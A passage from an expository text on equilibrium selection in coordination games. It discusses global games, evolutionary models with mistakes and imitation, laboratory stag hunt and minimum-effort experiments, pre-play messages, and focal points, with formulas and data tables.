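Carlsson and van Damme proved the result for all two-by-two games, including those where the players have different payoffs. In the limit, the shape of the errors makes no difference. Morris and Shin report that a single outcome often survives with more players and more actions too, but that the details of the errors can affect which one. The even-odds reasoning still extends to a stag hunt that needs all n hunters. A hunter at the cutoff is equally likely to have the lowest estimate, the highest, or any rank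 in between, so the chance that all the others have lower estimates and hunt stag is 1/n. Such a model therefore selects stag only when x is below 10/n.

### Public information

The argument depends on Ann being unsure whether Ben's estimate is above or below her own. Suppose both also read a public report of x, such as a price for hares posted in the market. If the report is accurate enough, Ann can predict Ben's estimate better from it than from her own observation, and at the cutoff she no longer thinks his estimate is equally likely to be above or below hers.

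Morris and Shin derive the exact condition for the investors' game. In the units of the stag hunt, with σ for the standard deviation of the private errors and τ for that of the public report, there is a single equilibrium for every possible report only if

100σ²(σ² + τ²) / (τ⁴(σ² + 2τ²)) ≤ 2π.

With τ = 1, the condition holds for σ up to about 0.34. If the report is twice as accurate, the condition holds only for σ below about 0.09. When the condition fails and the report puts x near 5, there are again several equilibrium cutoffs.

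A report can also override risk dominance while the equilibrium is still unique. With τ = 1 and σ = 0.3, if the reported value of x is 6, the hunters choose stag only when their estimate of x, which combines the report with what they saw, is below about 1.8. If the reported value is 4, they choose stag unless their estimate is above about 8.2. So if a hare is really worth 5.5 but is reported to be worth 4, almost everyone hunts stag, even though hare is risk-dominant. The report matters so much because each hunter knows that the other has read it. With σ = 0.1, the two cutoffs move back to about 4.6 and 5.4, so the original result needs private information to be much more precise than the report.

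Morris and Shin cite evidence on advertising that fits this mechanism. Chwe found that firms pay more per viewer to advertise during the Super Bowl, an American football final with a huge audience, and that those paying this premium sell products people want partly because others have them, such as a brand of computer, rather than products like batteries.

### Rare mistakes in a village

In Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and Young (1993), players act from habit rather than careful reasoning. They respond to what others did recently and occasionally make mistakes. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) describes a simple version. Each day, everyone in a village plays the game with everyone else, and each person chooses the best reply to what the village did the day before.

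Suppose the village has 100 people and x is 6. If nobody makes mistakes, the outcome depends only on the starting point, as it did with the basins of attraction. The village hunts stag for ever if more than about 60 per cent of people do so at the start, and hare for ever if fewer do.

Now suppose that each villager, with a small probability ε, does the opposite of what the rule requires. About 60 people must make a mistake on the same day to move the village from hare to stag, but only about 40 to move it from stag to hare. There are as many ways to pick 60 people out of 100 as to pick 40, so the chance of 60 mistakes is (ε/(1 − ε))²⁰ times the chance of 40. If people err one time in a hundred, a switch from stag to hare is roughly 10⁴⁰ times as likely on any day as a switch back. Over a long enough period, the village spends almost all its time hunting hare, whichever convention it started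 with.

As ε shrinks towards zero, the share of time spent on hare approaches 1. Game theorists call a convention stochastically stable if its share of time stays above zero in this limit. For other values of x, it takes about 100 − 10x mistakes to leave stag and about 10x to leave hare. These numbers are equal at x = 5, where risk dominance also switches from stag to hare. Players in Young's model consult an incomplete record of past play instead of a full count of yesterday's choices, but the model also selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games.

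### Mistakes that depend on the situation

Counting mistakes shows which convention is selected only if mistakes are equally likely under both. Bergin and Lipman doubt that they are. Most researchers in this literature interpret mistakes as experiments, and people who hunt stag have little reason to experiment because they already earn the highest payoff in the game. People who hunt hare might well try stag in the hope that others will follow.

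Their example has payoffs of 8 each in the better equilibrium and 6 each in the safer one, and its threshold is 60 per cent, the same as in the stag hunt at x = 6. They let people err at the rate ε in states from which the village drifts towards the safer equilibrium, and at the rate εᵃ in states from which it drifts towards the better one. In the village of 100, the probability of leaving hare is then of the order of ε⁶⁰, and the probability of leaving stag is of the order of ε⁴⁰ᵃ. If a is above 3/2, leaving stag becomes less likely than leaving hare as ε shrinks, so stag is the long-run outcome. If ε is one in a hundred, this requires stag hunters to err less than about once in a thousand choices.

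More generally, adding small mistakes at suitable rates can approximate any long-run pattern that is possible without mistakes. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) compares this general theorem to a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result in which almost any outcome can be an equilibrium. However, varying the rates can overturn risk dominance only if they shrink at different speeds. If people err three times as often under one convention as under the other, and the ratio stays at three as both rates shrink, the risk-dominant convention is still selected.

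It is hard to say which convention real mistakes would favor. If people take more care to avoid mistakes that would lose them more, the selection of hare at x = 6 gets stronger, because a lone deviator loses 6 by leaving the hare convention and only 4 by leaving the stag convention. If people experiment when they are dissatisfied, stag is favored instead. Bergin and Lipman do not choose between such accounts, and conclude that a theory must model why mistakes happen before it can predict anything from them.

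### Copying whoever did well

In the models so far, the villagers choose a best reply. In *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996), each villager meets only one random partner between decisions, and villagers then move towards whichever choice earned more on average instead of working out a best reply. With these two changes, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is the long-run outcome.

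Luck in meeting partners explains the reversal. In a village of 100 hare hunters at x = 6, suppose two people hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet. They earn 10 each while everyone else earns 6, so the whole village may copy them and switch to stag. Switching from stag to hare takes at least 29 mistakes. Even if every hare hunter meets a stag hunter, which is the worst possible luck for the stag hunters, 28 hare hunters leave them with an average of 6.1, and a 29th brings it below 6. At x = 9, where risk dominance heavily favours hare, leaving stag still takes at least ten mistakes, while leaving hare can take only two.

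Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* shows that village size matters here. In a village of ten at x = 9, a single hare hunter earns 9, while the nine stag hunters average 8.9 because one of them earns nothing. One mistake is now enough to end the stag convention, while ending the hare convention still takes two, so hare is the long-run outcome.

Risk dominance also predicts the outcome in very large villages if only one person revises at a time. Two lucky stag hunters can't then convert the whole village in a day, and with many pairs meeting, luck averages out, so average payoffs come close to what they would be if everyone met everyone. Miękisz proves that for any small fixed rate of mistakes, a large enough population of this kind hunts hare almost all the time. If everyone revises at once, stag keeps its advantage. So two models with the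 same payoffs and imitation rule can select different equilibria, depending on how many people there are, how often they make mistakes and whether they revise together.

### How long a switch takes

A long-run prediction is of little use if it takes too long to come true. Suppose the 100 villagers hunt every day and each errs one time in ten, which is a high error rate. The chance that 40 or more err on the same day is about 3 in 10¹⁵, so a village with a stag convention at x = 6 would keep it for around a trillion years. In a village of ten, four or five mistakes are enough to end the stag convention, so it would last between about two months and two years. The hare convention would last between about twenty and three hundred years, so in a group this small the theory might describe something a person could observe.

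Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that in large populations where anyone may meet anyone, history largely determines what people do. His alternative was a model in which people interact only with a few neighbours.

Suppose the 100 villagers live in a circle and each hunts equally often with the neighbour on either side. A villager with one neighbour who hunts hare has at most an even chance of being paired with a stag hunter. At x = 6 this is below the threshold of 0.6, so the villager hunts hare. If two adjacent people hunt hare by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the people on either side of them switch the next day. Hare hunting spreads by one person in each direction every day and covers the circle in 49 days. Even if each person errs only one time in a hundred, some pair of neighbours will err together about once in a hundred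 days. A patch of stag hunters in a hare village shrinks, because everyone at its edge has a neighbour who hunts hare.

The circle also makes the selection harder to reverse. Two mistakes are enough to move a circle of any size away from stag, but moving a circle of 100 away from hare takes at least 50. Bergin and Lipman's exponent would therefore have to exceed 25, rather than 1.5, for stag to be the long-run outcome. At x = 4, stag instead spreads from any adjacent pair of stag hunters, because one stag-hunting neighbour is then enough reason to hunt stag.

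*Building Stable Conventions* reports that when everyone errs at the same rate, the state in which the whole village plays the risk-dominant strategy is stochastically stable, whatever the network of contacts. The network can therefore change how long the village takes to reach that state without changing the long-run outcome. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* describes a recurrent finding that small, close-knit groups speed up change because a new practice can become established in one group and then spread to others.

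### Using these results in a forecast

Each proof supports a conditional forecast that a particular equilibrium will prevail if people choose in the assumed way and the noise has the assumed form. The global-games result suits strangers who each have good private information about the payoffs and little shared information. It does not predict what hunters who have watched each other hunt stag for years will do, because neither would start out thinking the other equally likely to hunt stag or hare. The evolutionary results do include past play, but they describe the long run, when the starting point no longer affects which equilibrium prevails.

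Suppose an observer knows that x is 6 and that a village of 100, where everyone meets everyone, hunted stag last month. The waiting time implies a probability close to 1 that the village is hunting stag today, and this is the only sensible prior of the two the model offers for someone about to join the hunt. The other comes from stochastic stability, which implies a probability close to 1 that the village is hunting hare at some very distant date.

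If the observer knows nothing about last month, the model still doesn't provide a prior for today. For a young village, the observer has to guess how villages start, as with the basin-of-attraction prior. For an old settlement spread along a road, where people deal mainly with their neighbours and don't copy anyone, Ellison's result is a good reason to expect hare.

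## Laboratory games that vary the payoffs

Experimenters test the two criteria by paying people to play coordination games and varying the payoffs. In a typical experiment, students at separate computers see a table of payoffs in money or points and choose between options with neutral labels such as "1" and "2". Their partners are anonymous and usually change each round. In the simplest games, one option corresponds to stag and the other to hare. Payoff dominance always predicts stag, and risk dominance predicts hare whenever the threshold probability for stag is above 1/2.

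### Early failures to reach the best equilibrium

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross published some of the earliest tests in a 1990 article. The working paper behind that article, *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (Ross, Cooper and colleagues, 1987), found that people who played repeatedly settled into an equilibrium, but not always the one that was best for both. Their choice of equilibrium could also depend on the payoffs of a dominated option, meaning one that always pays less than some other option.

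Suppose Ann and Ben play the stag hunt at x = 4 and can also rest at home, which always pays 3. Hare always pays more, so neither should rest. But Ann might think there is a 20 per cent chance that Ben will rest, and a 40 per cent chance each that he will hunt stag or hare. If a stag hunter gets 10 when the partner rests, stag is worth 6 on average and hare is worth 4. If a stag hunter instead gets nothing and a hare hunter gets 10 when the partner rests, stag is worth 4 and hare 5.2. Changing these payoffs can therefore reverse Ann's choice even if Ben would never rest. Comparing the deviation losses between stag and hare would not predict this reversal, because those losses are the same in both versions. Ross and colleagues explained their results in a similar way, using a modified tracing procedure in which players initially assign some probability to their partner cooperating even when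 cooperation is dominated.

The same four researchers ran a plain stag hunt in 1992. Players who both hunted stag got 1,000 points each, a hare hunter always got 800, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. These payoffs are equivalent to x = 8. Thirty people played 22 rounds with changing partners, and the share who hunted stag fell from 57 per cent in the first round to 3 per cent in the last.

Later experiments gave more mixed results. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024) pooled 182 sessions from ten experiments in which hare was risk-dominant or, in a few games, tied with stag. On average, 61 per cent of people hunted stag in the first round and 37 per cent in the last. Stag was therefore the better prediction for the first round and hare for the last. Neither prediction would have worked well for every group, since in 18 per cent of the sessions at least four people in five were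 still hunting stag in the last round.

### Group size and the hold of early outcomes

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied a game with larger groups, in which each person chose an effort from 1 to 7. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the payoff in dollars as

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

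Everyone choosing the same effort is an equilibrium, whatever the effort level. Each person gets $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. Someone who chooses 7 while another person chooses 1 gets $0.10.

If players can choose only the highest effort, 7, or the lowest, 1, choosing 7 pays 60 cents more than choosing 1 when everyone else chooses 7, and 60 cents less when anyone else chooses 1. Choosing 7 therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, that partner must be more than 50 per cent likely to choose 7, but in a group of 15 people who decide independently, each of the other 14 must be more than 95 per cent likely to do so.

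The groups had 14 to 16 members and stayed together for ten rounds. First choices varied widely, but 72 per cent of the players dropped to the lowest effort within the ten rounds. The experimenters then made effort free for some of the groups, and 84 per cent of the players chose 7 straight away. When effort became costly again, 84 per cent dropped to the lowest effort within five rounds, although everyone had just seen the others choose 7.

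Players from the same groups behaved differently in pairs, even with the same payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90 per cent of players reached effort 7 within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts varied with no clear trend. The changing pairs are better for judging the effect of group size, because someone with a permanent partner can also choose a high effort to encourage a high effort later. Payoff dominance predicts 7 for groups of every size, so it fails badly in the large ones. Risk dominance fits better, because it ranks the highest and lowest efforts equally in a pair and ranks the lowest well ahead in a large group.

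Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) replaced the lowest effort with the median, the middle effort when the group's choices are put in order. Groups of nine played a game with the payoff

0.60 + 0.10 × M − 0.05 × (M − own effort)²,

where M is the median. The best equilibrium again has everyone choosing 7 and getting $1.30. With three minor exceptions, every group converged within ten rounds on the median of its own first round. Once everyone chooses 4, for example, each gets $1.00. A person who tries 7 gets $0.55 and can't move the median alone. The first-round median varied considerably, so the best forecast for a new group would be a range of outcomes, but after one round an observer could predict the rest very well.

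*The Saga of KPR* (Sharma and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar result in a median game with one good equilibrium and one poor one. Groups stayed near whichever equilibrium they started near.

History can also help large groups coordinate in the lowest-effort game. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, report that in Weber (2006), small groups that coordinated well continued to do so as new members joined. In an experiment by Brandts and Cooper (2006), better incentives raised effort, which didn't fall all the way back when the original payoffs returned. Two groups with the same size and payoffs can therefore behave quite differently because their histories differ.

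### Games with the same threshold

Most early stag hunts had thresholds well above 1/2, so they couldn't show whether people respond to risk dominance itself or to some related feature of the payoffs. Straub (1995) varied the threshold, giving five groups of ten people a different game each for nine rounds, with a new partner every round. By the end, almost everyone in the groups with thresholds of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 was choosing stag, while the groups with thresholds of 3/4 and 4/5 had moved to hare. Risk dominance would suggest stag at low thresholds and hare at high ones, but the switch came at a higher threshold than it predicts, since hare is already risk-dominant at 2/3. However, each game had only one group, so chance could easily have affected where the switch occurred.

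Schmidt and colleagues (2003) had 160 people play four games for eight rounds, with 40 people in each game and no pair meeting twice. Two games had a threshold of 1/2 and two had a threshold of 3/4. The two games with a threshold of 3/4 ended very differently, which the threshold can't explain. If we rescale the payoffs so that two stag hunters get 10 each and a lone stag hunter gets 0, hare always paid 7.5 in one of these games, and roughly 60 per cent of people hunted stag in the last round. In the other, hare paid 6 against hare and 8 against stag, and only 20 per cent hunted stag in the last round.

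Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) proposed that the strength of the incentive matters as well as its direction. Their optimization premium is the extra payoff a player expects from the better reply. If the partner hunts stag with probability p and the threshold is p*, the better choice earns

L × |p − p*|

more than the other, where L is the sum of a player's deviation losses at the two equilibria. Many authors use the name for L itself, because L is what varies between games with the same threshold. A large L makes mistakes expensive, so people should learn the better reply faster. If most people in a group start below the threshold, that means moving to hare faster.

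Battalio and colleagues compared three games with a threshold of 0.8. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds, with random partners. The table gives the payoffs on a scale where two stag hunters get 45 each and a lone stag hunter gets 0.

| Hare against stag | Hare against hare | L | Relative riskiness | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 40 | 50 | 0.11 | 53% | 31% |
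| 40 | 20 | 25 | 0.44 | 70% | 55% |
| 42 | 12 | 15 | 0.67 | 75% | 71% |

The shares come from *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020), which pooled eight earlier experiments. The last row also includes 64 people who played the same game in a later experiment. Stag hunting fell fastest where L was largest, as the optimization premium predicts. By round 75, the average across all three games had fallen to 24 per cent.

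However, the share of people hunting stag already differed in the first round, before anyone could have learned. Other features of the payoffs changed along with L. Two stag hunters earned only 5 more than two hare hunters in the first game, but 33 more in the third. Hare also became less safe. Dubois, Willinger and Van Nguyen (2012) measured this with relative riskiness, which is how much the payoff from hare depends on the partner's choice, divided by how much the payoff from stag does. It is zero in the basic stag hunt, where a hare is worth x whatever the partner does, and it rises as hare becomes less safe.

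To separate the two measures, Dubois and colleagues repeated the third game and added two others that were rescaled versions of each other. The new games also had a threshold of 0.8, but their relative riskiness was 0.25. On average, 72 per cent of people hunted stag in the first round of the new games and 55 per cent in the eighth. Silva's analysis of the ten experiments suggests that relative riskiness helped to predict first choices and that the optimization premium was a weak predictor of final ones, after accounting for Silva's own measure of the trade-off between payoff and risk.

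The clearest evidence against relying on the threshold comes from two games that Kendall (2022) tested on 128 people. In both, hunting stag paid 11 more than hunting hare if the partner hunted stag, and 13 less if the partner hunted hare. The games therefore had the same threshold, about 0.54, and the same L. They also had the same relative riskiness. But two stag hunters earned only 1 more than two hare hunters in the first game, and 71 more in the second. Between rounds 1 and 75, the share of people who hunted stag fell from 64 to 50 per cent in the first game and rose from 81 to 88 per cent in the second.

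These games test Harsanyi and Selten's axiom of best-reply invariance, which requires games with the same best replies to have the same ranking of equilibria. A player who cared only about the consequences of their own choice and held the same beliefs about the partner in both games would have acted the same way in each. Many people apparently gave weight to what the pair could earn together, or expected their partner to. The evidence is still limited, because results varied widely among the four groups that played the first game. By the end, one group was hunting only stag, another almost only hare, and the other two were about evenly split.

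The next table shows how much behaviour varied across the experiments discussed so far and the games that Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001) ran without messages. It leaves out Straub's game with a threshold of 1/3 because Silva collected only games in which stag was not risk-dominant.

| Experiment | People | Rounds | Thresholds | Stag in first round | Stag in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues (1992) | 30 | 22 | 0.80 | 57% | 3% |
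| Straub | 40 | 9 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 53% | 48% |
| Battalio and colleagues | 192 | 75 | 0.80 | 63% | 24% |
| Clark and colleagues | 100 | 10 | 0.75 to 0.88 | 43% | 10% |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 160 | 8 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 61% | 66% |
| Dubois and colleagues | 192 | 75 | 0.80 | 77% | 39% |
| Kendall | 128 | 75 | 0.54 | 73% | 69% |

Some of the variation may come from how the experimenters matched people. Among games with a threshold of 0.8, Dal Bó and colleagues found that people chose stag more often in experiments where they could expect to meet the same partner more frequently.

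### Sixteen stag hunts side by side

Dal Bó and colleagues also ran a new experiment, published in 2021, to compare many games while keeping everything else the same. In each of 15 rounds, 70 students at Brown University saw 16 stag hunts on one screen and made a choice in each. They had a new partner every round. Two stag hunters always got 90 points each, and two hare hunters always got 60 each. The other two payoffs varied, and the table shows ten of the games in order of threshold.

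| Hare against stag | Stag against hare | Threshold for stag | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 25 | 20 | 0.38 | 73% | 91% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 65 | 40 | 0.44 | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 10 | 0.53 | 43% | 19% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
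| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |

Stag hunting became less common as the threshold rose, and the relationship grew stronger with experience. Risk dominance predicted the majority choice in 13 of the 16 games in the first round. In the last round it predicted 14 and got one wrong, and choices in the remaining game were evenly split. Its accuracy for individual choices rose from 63 per cent in the first round to 79 per cent in the last, while that of payoff dominance fell from 61 to 51 per cent.

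Neither criterion explains some of the differences between games and between sessions. Two games had thresholds of 0.43 and 0.44, but 57 per cent of people hunted stag in the last round of one and 84 per cent in the other. A lone stag hunter got 10 points in the first and 40 in the second, so people may have considered the worst outcome as well as the threshold. Behaviour also varied within the game with a threshold of 0.43, where more than 90 per cent of people in one session came to hunt stag but fewer than 20 per cent did in another.

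These data allow a rough test of the priors built earlier from the two criteria, if each prior's probability of stag is treated as a forecast of the share of people who choose stag. The table shows how far each forecast was from the actual share, in percentage points, averaged over the 16 games.

| Prior | Average error in round 1 | Average error in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, by payoff dominance | 39 | 49 |
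| Certainty, by risk dominance | 37 | 21 |
| In proportion to the loss products | 17 | 15 |
| By basin of attraction | 16 | 18 |
| Even odds in every game | 15 | 30 |

The graded priors predicted choices better than either all-or-nothing prior in both rounds, but in the first round they did no better than assuming even odds in every game. They implied that almost nobody would hunt stag when the threshold was very high, but about half of people did. The payoffs were more useful for predicting the choices of experienced players. By round 15, weighting the equilibria by their loss products produced half the error of assuming even odds.

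The results might have been different if people had played one game at a time. Dal Bó and colleagues gave 68 other people only the game with a threshold of 0.62, in which hare was risk-dominant. Stag hunting started at a higher level than when the same game was one of sixteen on the screen, and it rose to a high rate with experience instead of falling to 20 per cent. Complexity did not seem to explain the difference, since adding three more options to the single game had little effect. But in the first round of the sixteen-game sessions, people hunted stag more often when neighbouring games on the screen had lower thresholds. A prediction based only on one game's payoffs can therefore miss the effect of the other games people are playing.

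Dal Bó and colleagues also tested whether risk aversion made people avoid stag. Another 70 people played for points that were chances of winning a fixed $35 prize, so 90 points meant a 90 per cent chance. Under standard utility theory, someone with only two possible prizes should maximise the chance of the larger one, however much they dislike risk. The 70 people behaved almost exactly like those paid in money, with no significant differences by the last round. This makes it unlikely that the criteria failed because the experimenters calculated the thresholds with money instead of utility.

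Researchers have applied the same measure to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the counterpart to stag is cooperating until the other player defects. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled fifteen such experiments and found little cooperation unless this strategy was risk-dominant. When it was, cooperation rose as the threshold fell. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2025) continues this work on equilibrium selection in repeated games.

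### Games that change from round to round

Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) gave groups of eight people 75 similar but not identical stag hunts. They varied the payoff for hare and shuffled the labels and positions of the options so that nobody could form a habit of pressing one button. Groups that settled on a convention hunted stag, even in games where hare was risk-dominant. One possible reason is that stag is also risk-dominant when hare pays little. People could succeed with stag in those games and then expect their partners to try it in games where hare was risk-dominant.

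This design is close to a global game, in which payoffs vary and each player sees them with a small private error. *When less information is good enough* (Van Huyck, Viriyavipart and Brown, 2018) compared the two directly. Groups of eight played 100 rounds, and in each round each person earned their average payoff against the other seven. Some groups saw the exact value of the hare, while in others each person saw a private estimate of it.

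With private estimates, the theory predicts that people will switch from stag to hare at about x = 5. Individual switching points ranged from about 4.7 to 10.3 in the same units, and the most common rule people reported was the payoff-dominant one, hunting stag until x reached 10. Groups that saw the exact value of x behaved much the same. Questionnaire answers suggest that many people began with wishful thinking, and that when several members of a group started with low switching points, the others had to lower theirs. The researchers doubted that their result supported payoff dominance in general, since players in other stag hunts with known payoffs had often ended up hunting hare.

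Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, had earlier made a similar comparison in a game modelled on a currency attack, which succeeds if enough people join. They also found only small differences between public and private information. With public information, people's switching points lay between the global-games and payoff-dominant predictions, and with private information they were somewhat closer to the global-games prediction. When the experimenters changed the payoffs, the switching points moved in the direction the theory predicts. The theory was therefore better at predicting how behaviour would change than exactly where people would switch.

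In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (2009), the same three researchers asked people to choose between a safe amount and a coordination game, and between a safe amount and a lottery with known odds. By comparing the two sets of choices, they estimated how likely each person thought the group was to coordinate. Most people underestimated the chance of success when only a few others had to join, and overestimated it when many had to. The best reply to people's choices was close to the global-games solution, so that solution may work better as advice to a player than as a forecast of what other players will do.

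A group's experience with stag hunts can also affect how it plays other games. But when Cooper and Van Huyck tested two groups of eight that had learned to hunt stag in the changing games, both soon fell to the safest effort in the lowest-effort game. That game is much more demanding because success depends on all seven other players instead of one partner.

The two researchers then designed an easier test. Each player tried to match a certain rank among the other seven players' choices, such as the lowest or second-lowest, and the rank changed from round to round. People who had already played the stag hunts made higher choices than people who hadn't, and groups that had settled on stag made the highest. Players' first choices in the stag hunts did little to predict their choices in this test, so the effect seems to have come from what they learned during the stag hunts.

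### Messages before the choice

Aumann argued that a promise to hunt stag carries no information if a hare hunter also gains when the partner hunts stag. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on students in Barcelona with three such games. Two stag hunters got 90 each and two hare hunters got 70 each. A hare hunter whose partner hunted stag got 80, and the partner got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the game. Stag therefore had the higher expected payoff only if the partner's probability of hunting stag exceeded 2/3, 6/7 or 7/8, respectively. People played ten rounds with random partners from groups of six, and in some sessions one member of each pair sent a written message stating their intended choice.

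| Setting | Stag choices | Pairs in which both hunted stag |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 35% | 16% |
| Message sent before the sender chose | 91% | 86% |
| Message sent after the sender had chosen | 47% | 38% |

When senders wrote their messages before choosing, they promised to hunt stag 95 per cent of the time and kept 94 per cent of those promises. In the game where the receiver should hunt stag only if the sender is at least 7/8 (87.5 per cent) likely to do so, senders kept 79 of 89 promises, or 88.8 per cent, so hunting stag was still a slightly better reply.

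When senders chose their action before sending their message, 82 per cent still promised stag, but only 57 per cent of those promises were true. Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument would be stronger in this case. Results varied widely between groups. After promises of stag, senders and receivers in one group chose stag all 60 times, but in another only 3 times out of 46.

Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate but only about one in ten of them did, so a general reluctance to lie can't explain why the early promises worked in the stag hunt. Senders there may have kept their word because they expected the receiver to believe them and choose stag, which made stag the better choice for them too.

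Messages helped less in the experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton. In their game, two stag hunters got 1,000 each, two hare hunters got 700 each, and a hare hunter got 900 if the partner hunted stag. The threshold was again 7/8, and both players sent messages. Charness, citing an early draft of their paper, reports that messages raised stag hunting from 19 to 42 per cent. When both players had promised stag, only half of the choices were stag, compared with 96 per cent in a game where hare paid the same whatever the partner did. This comparison supports Aumann.

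Charness then used the payoffs from Clark and colleagues' game with Barcelona students, allowing one written message per pair, and 90 per cent of choices were stag. The payoffs alone therefore don't determine how much people trust a promise. The difference could come from the number of messages, their written form, or the students themselves, and neither experiment can separate these causes. Two-way messages sometimes lead to more stag hunting than one-way messages. In the 1992 stag hunt with x = 8, both players hunted stag in 53 per cent of pairs after one message and in 90 per cent after two.

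### Conditions the experiments leave untested

The stakes in these experiments are small. In the sixteen-game experiment, hunting stag together paid at most $28 more than hunting it alone, and the experimenters paid each person for only one of 240 choices, so the average stake was at most about 12 cents per choice. People deciding whether to join a strike or leave money in a bank that might fail have far more to lose, and could be much more cautious or think much harder.

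Most players were students, and each experiment usually recruited them at a single university. They may have had similar expectations about one another before the first round, which would make coordination easier. Comparisons between populations are a better test of how far such results generalize.

The experimenters also gave the options neutral names, so people had little reason to like one for its own sake, as a villager might enjoy hunting hare alone. Paying people in chances of a prize addresses their attitude to risk but not such preferences. The experimenters also told everyone the payoffs. An observer outside the laboratory has to estimate them and may get the threshold wrong, whichever selection rule the observer uses. The error rates above therefore apply to an observer who already knows the payoffs, and one who has to guess them would probably do worse.

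## Experiments on labels and comparisons between populations

The predictions of payoff dominance and risk dominance depend only on a game's payoffs. Experimenters can therefore find out what these criteria miss by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing the labels on the options or the population the players come from. Either change can alter which equilibrium people reach.

### Focal points

In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling asked 42 people to choose heads or tails. They would win if they chose the same side as a partner they couldn't talk to. The payoffs gave no reason to prefer either side, and two people choosing at random would match half the time. But 36 of the 42 chose heads, so a random pair from the group would have matched about 75 per cent of the time.

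Schelling called options like heads focal points. A focal point stands out to the players for reasons other than the payoffs, and each player can expect the other to notice it too. It doesn't have to be better than the alternatives in any other way. In Schelling's words, "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key".

What people recognise depends on what they know. When Schelling asked where to meet someone in New York, the most common answer was Grand Central Station, which may not occur to someone who has never been there. *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (Abitbol, 2009) adapted Schelling's questions for people from 45 countries and replaced this one with a choice of capital city. The paper also cites evidence that people from different places notice different things. When Masuda and Nisbett showed Americans and Japanese people the same underwater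 scenes, the Japanese said more about the background and how things were related.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested 178 people on questions like Schelling's. They told some people to pick any answer they liked and others to try to match a partner. Of those trying to match, 87 per cent chose heads, which gives a random pair a 77 per cent chance of matching. On the full set of questions, Abitbol reports, even people who were just picking matched more often than chance would predict, so some answers come to mind more readily for everyone. People trying to match did better still, so they must have been doing more than following their own inclinations. They could have been guessing what others would pick, or looking for a rule that would lead both players to the same answer.

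These two ways of thinking often lead to the same choice, but not always. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose the same plant from a list of four: rose, tulip, lily and nettle. If Ann guesses what Ben would naturally pick, she will probably choose rose. If she looks for a rule that singles out one option, she may choose nettle, the only one that people don't grow for its flowers.

In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham to test whether people look for a shared rule or guess what others would pick. The Amsterdam results favoured the shared rule and the Nottingham results favoured guessing. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people's reasoning depends on the context of the decision. Two samples from two cities can't show that Dutch and British people reason differently, but they do show that an observer who knows which option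 is most popular and which is the odd one out may still not know which of them people will treat as focal. Researchers have since put the same questions to language models.

Labels also become less reliable when the players' interests diverge even slightly. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that people often coordinated on a strong label when the payoffs were equal. When each player did a little better at a different equilibrium, the label lost much of its effect and people often failed to match.

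The effect of such a small change is surprising. Suppose Ann and Ben each get $10 for matching on heads or tails, and the experimenter then adds 10 cents to Ben's payoff for heads and to Ann's payoff for tails. Ann should still choose heads if she thinks Ben is more than 50.2 per cent likely to do so, compared with 50 per cent before. If she expected Ben to choose heads with roughly the probability found in the coin experiments, the extra 10 cents would not change her choice, so it must mainly affect what the players expect of each other. Ann may start to wonder whether Ben will insist on heads or accept tails, and Ben may wonder the same about Ann. *Compromise or Alternation?* reviews later research and similarly concludes that even minor differences in payoffs can make players less confident that they will coordinate.

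Payoff dominance selects neither side before or after the change. Risk dominance also selects neither, because the products of the deviation losses tie in both versions, at 100 before the change and 101 after it. An observer using either criterion would therefore expect no difference in behaviour.

### What the criteria predict in each comparison

Studies that compare populations have used several kinds of game. The table shows what each criterion predicts in five of them. These predictions do not vary by population.

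| Game and participants | Payoffs if players coordinate | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing money, India and United States | 30, 30 or 20, 50 or 50, 20 | No prediction | An unequal division, but not which one |
| Repeated stag hunt, high and low castes in India | 4, 4 for stag or 1, 1 for hare | Stag | Hare |
| Assigning circles to squares, Israel and China | 1 point each for any match | No prediction | No prediction |
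| Battle of the sexes, India and Norway | 1,000, 500 or 500, 1,000 | No prediction | No prediction |
| Lowest-effort game in groups of six, Denmark | More for everyone at higher efforts | Highest effort | Lowest effort |

### Dividing money in India and the United States

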